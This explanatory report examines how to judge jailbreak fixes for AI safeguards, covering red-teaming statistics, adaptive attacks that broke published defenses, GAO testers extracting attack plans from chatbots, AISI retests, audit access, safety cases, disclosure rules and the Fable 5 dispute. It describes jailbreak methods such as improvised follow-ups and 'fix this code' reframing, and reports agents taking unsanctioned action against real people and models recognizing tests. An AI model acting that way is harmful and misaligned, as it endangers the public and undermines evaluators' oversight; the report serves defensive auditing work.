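The 3/n bound for independent random trials doesn't help interpret these red-teaming results. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours. If these had been independent random trials and all had failed, the bound on the success rate would be about 1 in 66,000. But the red-teamers averaged almost two attempts a minute, so many attempts were probably small variations on the same few ideas. If none of those ideas could work, another 198,000 variations on them would fail too.

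Successful attacks also need checking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic test in which one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The deployed system did have a gap, but retraining the classifier would not have closed it.

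A jailbreak may also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. But developers can't count on this, because OpenAI's best universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol barely reduced the model's hacking ability.

### Defenses that fell to adaptive attackers

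Researchers first saw how misleading failed attacks can be in work on image classifiers. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Many papers proposed defenses that had passed the tests of the researchers who designed them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such pictures. A year later, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference and defeated six completely and one partly.

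Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They broke all 12, in most cases with a success rate above 90%.

Two of the twelve defenses tested were designed to stop jailbreaks. One was a learned prefix, and the best automated attack succeeded against it 98% of the time. The other trained the model on examples of attacks, and the success rate against it was 100%. Results were similar for the other ten defenses, which were designed to stop prompt injection. One of these had a 2% attack success rate on a fixed public test but 96% against an adaptive attack. The most resistant of the four filters tested still let through 71% of attacks.

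Knowing how a defense worked made it easier to beat. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time against a defense called MELON without any information about its design. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search full details of the design, its success rate rose to 95%.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and they found successful attacks in every scenario. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants, taken together, in 100%.

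These results don't show that a real attacker could break every defense with limited resources. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether they could break each defense, not how hard it would be. Their automated attack on the filters also received each filter's confidence score, which a chatbot user normally wouldn't see. They tested mostly academic defenses, one at a time, although they report that combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

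### Measuring the attacker's cost

If a determined expert can break almost any system, testing only whether a jailbreak exists will give the same result for almost all of them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, reported a 100% success rate across frontier models, but also said that jailbreaking them had become much harder. The change in difficulty is more useful for judging a fix, which may be worthwhile if it increases the time an attack takes from ten minutes to several weeks.

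A failed search gives a lower limit on this cost, under a strong assumption. Suppose that testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of one every T hours. The chance that they find none in H hours is

P(no jailbreak found) = e^(−H/T).

Setting this to 5% gives T ≈ H/3. So if testers find nothing in 300 hours, the 95% lower bound on the average time to find a jailbreak is about 100 hours.

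The bound assumes that every hour of testing is equally likely to produce a jailbreak, but an expert's hundredth hour may be far more likely to produce one than a beginner's first. The bound also applies only to attackers who resemble the testers.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published results from two of the largest such searches. In the one Sharma and colleagues describe, it invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400).

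No participant got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unprotected model, and none got more than six with detail similar to that model's. Participants did extract some harmful information. The prototype refused far more requests than later versions, which probably made it harder to jailbreak.

The estimated effort works out to about 12 hours per invited person, which may not have been long enough. When Anthropic later tested a more practical version of the same design, red-teamers found four attacks that got the model to answer every target question with half the detail of an unprotected model. The testers reported that these attacks took an average of 27 hours to find.

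Cunningham and colleagues compare that version with three newer designs. They count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
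| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers took 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability in the production system. It must have produced answers to six or seven of the eight questions, which is arguably enough to count as universal under the paper's definition. By the H/3 formula, testers of this kind would need at least 580 hours on average to find an attack that produces answers to all eight.

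The trend in the table is encouraging, but the last row contains too few vulnerabilities to establish it. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If discoveries are independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% at that rate and about 48% at the two-stage system's rate. The production system may well be more robust than the two-stage version, but the difference in their counts is very weak evidence of it.

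The bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty program did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates attackers' costs in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nonprofit tested several companies' models with the same set of attacks in June and July 2026. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. It adapted them instead of copying them because it expected developers to have already patched the exact prompts in circulation.

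The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together, across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a domain if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and dropped any that worked on fewer than half.

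The table counts each combination that was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. They are also based on trying combinations at random. The expert's combinations worked 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini, so an experienced attacker would probably pay much less.

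FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the result for the two models with no successful jailbreaks is "not a certificate of safety". The 1,000 combinations tested were random, so the 3/n bound roughly applies. Zero successes are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

The automated grader may also have missed some successes, since it missed 23.6% of the jailbroken answers that people identified in a sample. At that rate, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the grader missed about a third, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and would not count. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. Because the same grader scored both models,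 this is good evidence of an improvement, but it is weak evidence that Grok 4.5 has no universal biology jailbreaks.

The largest limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance. Some sent a scripted follow-up message, but none changed in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they require more resources, but acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

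FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 at the end of June and found no universal jailbreak among the same 1,500 combinations. But CNAS reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found one in April, within six hours. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak by June, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Still, someone who had seen only FAR.AI's result could easily have overestimated how hard the model was to break. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although CNAS reports that the institute had jailbroken it within hours.

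FAR.AI's test is most useful as a minimum standard, because it checks whether a model resists low-effort, widely known techniques that other companies' safeguards already stop. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to harder attacks.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy and spending for Congress, posed as ordinary users and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on November 18, 2026, covers these tests.

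In less than 12 hours each, all four chatbots produced information that GAO judged could feasibly be used to carry out an attack. Two gave information for building and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two for attacking the electrical grid. The information wasn't new, but the chatbots combined it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

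Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the testers got around these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the full report, the testers began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only when they improvised follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers. A test limited to the prewritten prompts would therefore have found no failures in the safeguards.

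Other testers have succeeded with short conversations. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers at Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Across the 15 models Cisco tested, attack success rates ranged from 8% to 88%.

Scoring each answer separately can hide a failure that emerges over a whole conversation. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the GAO testers and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its policy. Yet the testers obtained a plan that GAO considered viable from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI and GAO may also disagree about what the model should have refused.

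GAO's results can't be used to rank the platforms. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO randomly assigned each platform to a single scenario and labeled them A to D without publishing which was which. Four tests are too few to usefully estimate how often such an attempt succeeds. According to Brinsa, all four companies have pointed out that their products have changed since the spring.

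GAO's tests are consistent with FAR.AI's finding that some Claude and GPT models withstood its attacks. GAO needed only one plan from each platform, while FAR.AI required a single technique to work on three-quarters of the requests in a domain. GAO's testers could also adapt to each answer. A system can therefore resist known universal jailbreaks and still help a patient user with one dangerous project.

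### What makes a null result informative

A null result is more informative if the testers would probably have found a jailbreak if one existed. Several choices affect how likely they are to find one, and a developer can make most of these choices before the search begins.

Testers need to know what the fix does. A real attacker may work it out eventually, and the MELON result suggests that this knowledge can make a large difference. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red-teamers the details of every defense in the system. Developers have a reason to keep some of these details secret, and Sharma and colleagues left some out of their paper for security, but developers can still share them with testers in confidence.

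Incentives matter because good testers can spend their time elsewhere. Suppose an expert expects a search for a universal jailbreak to take 100 hours and to have a 10% chance of success. A $15,000 prize is then worth an average of $15 an hour, which few experts would accept. An unclaimed prize may mean that the system is robust, or that the people most able to break it didn't try for long.

Adding testers helps most when they think differently from one another. If 400 testers each have an independent 1% chance of finding a particular jailbreak, the chance that they all miss it is about 2%. If they all try the same ideas, so that either everyone finds it or nobody does, the chance is 99%. Automated search can add some of this variety by trying combinations that a person would find too tedious. People beat automated search in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, so it doesn't replace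 them, but the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system used it alongside their own manual attempts.

The developer should also set the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise it can end the search at a convenient moment, or keep patching the system until a period without jailbreaks looks like success. Brinsa reports that GAO planned to end each test when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. If a developer changes the safeguards during a test, only the hours after the last change count toward the final version. A 1,700-hour search with a patch after hour 1,500 includes only 200 hours on the final system. With no jailbreak in those 200 hours, the lower bound on the average search time per jailbreak falls from about 570 hours to 67.

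It also helps to show that the same search can find jailbreaks. FAR.AI's attacks broke Grok and Gemini, so we know they can work, even though they failed against Fable 5. To test a jailbreak fix, the developer could also give the testers the old version, without telling them about the reported jailbreak. If they can't break the old version, which has a known gap, their failure to break the fixed one is weak evidence that the fix works.

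## What an outside auditor needs to check a fix

Developers choose their own tests for a fix and have an interest in passing them, so an outside check is more credible. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with several leading developers to attack their safeguards. In 2026 it tested two OpenAI models, and neither test ended with confirmation that OpenAI had closed the safety gap.

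### The tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request the company had supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards.

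OpenAI also says that the launch version, released in April 2026, blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. It describes those campaigns separately from AISI's test, so the statement may not cover AISI's jailbreak. The fix may have worked, but OpenAI's report contains no outside confirmation of even the weakest of the five claims, that the reported prompt no longer worked.

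AISI got further with GPT-5.6, released in July. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system in response, and AISI attacked it again. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without appearing to make it less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

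These results are consistent with the first claim but are strong evidence against the third, at least for an attacker with AISI's skills and access. The repeated fixes would still help against copycats. They may also have made the next jailbreak harder to find, but "often within hours" is too vague to show whether they did.

### What a retest has to include

An auditor has to test the system that users will get, with the same classifiers, thresholds, sampling settings and tools. To check that the test version matches the live service, the developer could log the settings of both, and the auditor could send both the same prompts and compare the answers.

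Sometimes a test has to differ from the live service. For example, account bans would keep interrupting red-teamers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could handle this. The developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. This difference is acceptable because the developer knows about it and corrects for it. An accidental difference, as in the GPT-5.5 retest, can make the result unusable.

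The auditor also needs the version from before the fix, because a single search time is a poor measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, one discovery after six hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average search time of about 1.6 to 240 hours. More searches on the old version would narrow this range. If the old average was six hours, 18 hours without a jailbreak on the new version would be good evidence that the fix had helped. Showing that the average had risen at least tenfold, to 60 hours or more, would take about 180 hours without a jailbreak.

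Running the same prompts on both versions can also reveal new failures that the totals don't show. Suppose 60 of 300 attack prompts work on the old version and six work on the new one. The fix is probably an improvement, but if four of those six didn't work on the old version, it may also have opened a new gap. The auditor should then repeat the four prompts on both versions to rule out chance.

The test attacks should include the original jailbreak and variants the developer hasn't seen, with enough independent samples for a useful confidence bound. Clymer and colleagues add a rule that the developer must not train on the red team's queries, except through the same patching process it uses after release. Otherwise the safeguards may fit the testers' habits and still fail against other attackers. Four private organizations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI mitigated all their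 findings before launch. The mitigations probably improved the safeguards, but those attacks can no longer serve as unseen tests.

When retesting a fix, the auditor should also send harmless requests to the complete system. In OpenAI's tests of the model without its classifiers, the share of harmless biology requests refused fell from 8.3% for GPT-5.5 to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safety score on the most severe biology requests also fell slightly, from 0.958 to 0.943. Results may differ for the full system, particularly in cybersecurity, where OpenAI estimates that Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

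Finally, the auditor has to repeat the test after updates, because a model can change while keeping its name. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a safety score of 0.979 for requests about violent crime and 0.959 for self-harm. In July, its report on GPT-5.6 listed these scores as 0.940 and 0.917. OpenAI warns that such figures come from the latest version of each model, that results vary between runs, and that its graders and test data also change. Three older models had identical scores in both reports, which suggests that the grading hadn't changed, unless OpenAI copied the older figures. An outsider can't tell whether GPT-5.5 became less safe.

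### What access beyond prompting adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies them to jailbreak fixes.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in checking a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Testing what users can do |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Searching for attacks more efficiently |
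| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Running stronger attacks and looking for knowledge that the fix only hid |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and internal test results | Finding out what the developer changed and what it didn't test |

When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had been mostly black-box. For GPT-5.6, AISI had what OpenAI calls "extensive grey box access". During its testing, AISI could read the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' labels.

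Telling testers which layer blocked a request can greatly speed up their search for a jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak needs one trick to get past the model's refusals and another to get past the classifier, and one idea in 100 works for each. A tester who sees only that the system blocked the request has to guess both at once, which takes an average of 10,000 attempts, but knowing which layer blocked it lets them find the tricks separately in about 200. Ordinary attackers don't get this feedback, so AISI's search times probably understate how long an equally skilled outsider would need. The feedback still makes a retest more informative, because testers have only days or weeks to find what attackers may look for over many months.

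With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to complying. Gradient-based testing matters even for a model that users can reach only through a chat window, because attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on openly available models. An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly. If the model still refuses, this is stronger evidence of safety than resistance to prompts alone. If it complies, the result is harder to interpret, because there may be no prompt that produces those activations.

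Casper and colleagues also recommend giving auditors the old and new weights and the data used for retraining. If the data contained only single messages in English, for instance, the auditor would know to try long conversations and translations first.

Auditors also have reason to run black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. For a jailbreak fix, the two kinds of test work best together. The auditor can use internal access to find candidate attacks, then try them on the live system through an ordinary account.

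Giving auditors deeper access risks leaks that could expose trade secrets or let dangerous models reach people who would misuse them. Casper and colleagues suggest software that lets auditors test a model without copying its weights, or secure rooms at the developer's offices. They compare this with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those in financial auditing, would add protection.

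Tests with weakened safeguards can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Third party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* describes incidents in which the company's models accessed the public internet during third-party tests with reduced safeguards. One involved AISI, which had switched off the cyber classifiers to measure what the model could do. An AISI summary of an incident during one of its routine cyber tests describes AI agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". An auditor who wants to test models with reduced safeguards therefore needs a secure testing environment. AISI has since changed the security of its own.

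### Reading a model's activations

Access to a model's internals can sometimes reveal that a fix has hidden a problem instead of removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons in open models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case facts about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An auditor who could only question the models could have seen the same drop in correct answers either way, but a later jailbreak might recover hidden knowledge.

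Activations may also show whether a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for signs of this in what GPT-5.5 wrote during tests of whether it pursues goals its developers don't want. OpenAI reports that 22.1% of samples showed moderate or stronger signs, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent it had isolated from outside systems still identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

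None of these tests measured resistance to jailbreaks. But a model that recognizes a red-teamer might refuse more often than it would with an ordinary user, which would make a fix look better than it is. It might instead comply more often because it treats the exchange as having no real consequences. An auditor could check for either effect by hiding some of the attacks in realistic work.

Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers could set this worry aside for misuse. They reasoned that a model is unlikely to have a hidden goal of helping amateurs cause mass harm, and that models didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety tests. The first reason still seems sound, but the second is weaker now that models recognize tests more often. Even without a hidden goal, a model can be more cautious in situations that resemble its safety training.

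A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports such cases in Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. They trained both to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activation. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

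Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully understand models' mechanisms and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026). One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

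Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Casper and colleagues hoped that understanding a model's computations could provide evidence that a failure doesn't exist, which prompting can't do. That isn't yet possible for a large model. An auditor can use these tools to decide where to look for a failure, but not to prove that none remains.

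### Joining the evidence into a safety case

After a retest, someone has to decide whether the many separate results together justify releasing the model. One method is a safety case, which has long been used for other dangerous technologies. A UK Ministry of Defence standard, quoted in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines this as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

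AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for building one:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards and explain how the developer will maintain them.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outsiders either gathering it or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

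Clymer and colleagues worked through a full example for a hypothetical assistant. Their top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. That claim depends on smaller ones, including that the test requests represent what attackers would ask, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the red-teamers are more skilled than the attackers. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. If the top claim depended on six such claims, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six were true would be about 74%.

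They then convert the red-teamers' effort into an estimate of harm. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower the risk by making attackers spend longer for the same chance of success:

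p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests the attacker needs answered, Q is the number they make per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get those r requests past the safeguards. The developer finds how much risk the assistant adds by subtracting the risk that would exist without it.

Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack. With an unprotected assistant, each needs 30 days and 150 answers for a 10% chance of success, and has no chance before then. If half of them are willing to work for 30 days, the expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one a year. If safeguards add 60 days, and only 5% of the attackers are willing to work for 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year. But a universal jailbreak that takes six hours to find and works on every request cuts the added delay to less than a day, so the expected number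 rises back to almost one a year.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps testing after release and has a month to respond if the risk starts to rise toward the threshold. In a simulation with illustrative figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. They acknowledge that this is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and much of the evidence in their example is expert judgment.

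The example also assumes that an attack takes an amateur at least two weeks of work. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 let the model itself carry out long hacking tasks, which could leave a developer much less time to respond. Clymer and colleagues treat threats that develop this quickly as an open problem, so their calculation may suit some weapons projects better than cyberattacks.

A safety case makes missing evidence easier to see, even when its numbers are rough. A written safety case for GPT-5.5 would have shown that no one outside OpenAI had confirmed that the final safeguards stopped AISI's jailbreak, and OpenAI would have had to explain why it was releasing the model anyway.

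### Who grades the fix, and who hears about it

Much of the evidence for a safety case comes from the developer, which usually also decides how serious a reported jailbreak is. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers have a reason to play jailbreaks down, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The rules for scoring severity are often secret and differ between companies. Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

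One study found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers must join a bounty program and sign a confidentiality agreement at both companies. Anthropic's agreement forbids discussing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. An outsider who suspects that a fix is incomplete may therefore have no legal way to say so in public. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a separate program for cyber jailbreaks that requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing, but doesn't pay them.

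Three other companies, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Anyone who reads about a working jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes it, and Nasr and colleagues found that knowing how a defense works makes it easier to beat. AISI accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs to see them. Google argues that disclosure programs don't suit jailbreaks because fixing one takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.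 They also suspect that developers want to avoid a written record of known dangers because it could help people who later sue them.

They ask developers to make four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Researchers should also be free to inform governments and other affected developers.
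- Developers should publish their rules for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting programs should run all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreak data and methods of fixing them with one another.

The first proposal is a sensible compromise. In conventional software, researchers often publish the details of a flaw once a patch is available. Doing the same for jailbreaks would be riskier, because a fix may block the reported prompt but leave similar ones working, as AISI expected for GPT-5.6. Keeping the full prompts secret reduces this risk, although a skilled attacker might still work out a jailbreak from a general description.

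In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse like CERT/CC, a US center that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would accept reports and grade them all by one standard, so developers would no longer control how serious a jailbreak appears. It would also notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies, pay and credit the researchers, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the developer took to fix them.

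But their plan doesn't give the clearinghouse the job of retesting the fixed system. If it relied on developers to report when a fix was finished, companies that declared success early would look better in its figures. Under that arrangement, OpenAI could have reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak as fixed in April without AISI's confirmation.

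## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

The US government's ban on foreign access to Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the reported jailbreak. Most of the public evidence that this fix worked comes from Anthropic.

### From release to return

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, asking developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Compliance was voluntary, and the order avoided a licensing system, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. A person close to the company, quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

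Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings to senior officials on Thursday, June 11. Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

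The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a license to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the US, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Talks in Washington followed. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new classifier.

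The lifting of export restrictions on Fable 5 doesn't show that officials had verified the fix, because the fix may not have been the only reason for the decision. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His letter to the company, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, cites Anthropic's promises to work on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. DW lists another promise, to look for security risks proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. An official had told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had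 strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

### What the researchers found

The fullest public description of the research comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic showed her a paper, apparently the Amazon report, and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs.

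Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws when the company gave them the same problems. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

Officials described a much more serious result, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes such a result. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, so the company may not have seen everything officials had.

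Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. The researchers used known and planted flaws, which let them check the answers. An attacker could submit other code, in which Fable 5 might find flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic could test this by collecting flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models don't, then counting how many the original Fable 5 reveals when asked to fix the code. Anthropic has not published such a test.

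### Whether the request should count as a jailbreak

Moussouris argued that the reported behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because the request was defensive. Defenders need a model to repair flaws, explain the repairs and write tests for them. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, and anyone can then see where the flaw was by comparing the old code with the new. Blocking the request takes the same help away from defenders. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

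The case for the government is that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous for general release without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people can easily jailbreak the safeguards, the public version could pose a risk that would prompt government intervention in other technologies. Officials may have had other reasons to act quickly. Nolan cites a Semafor report that they suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

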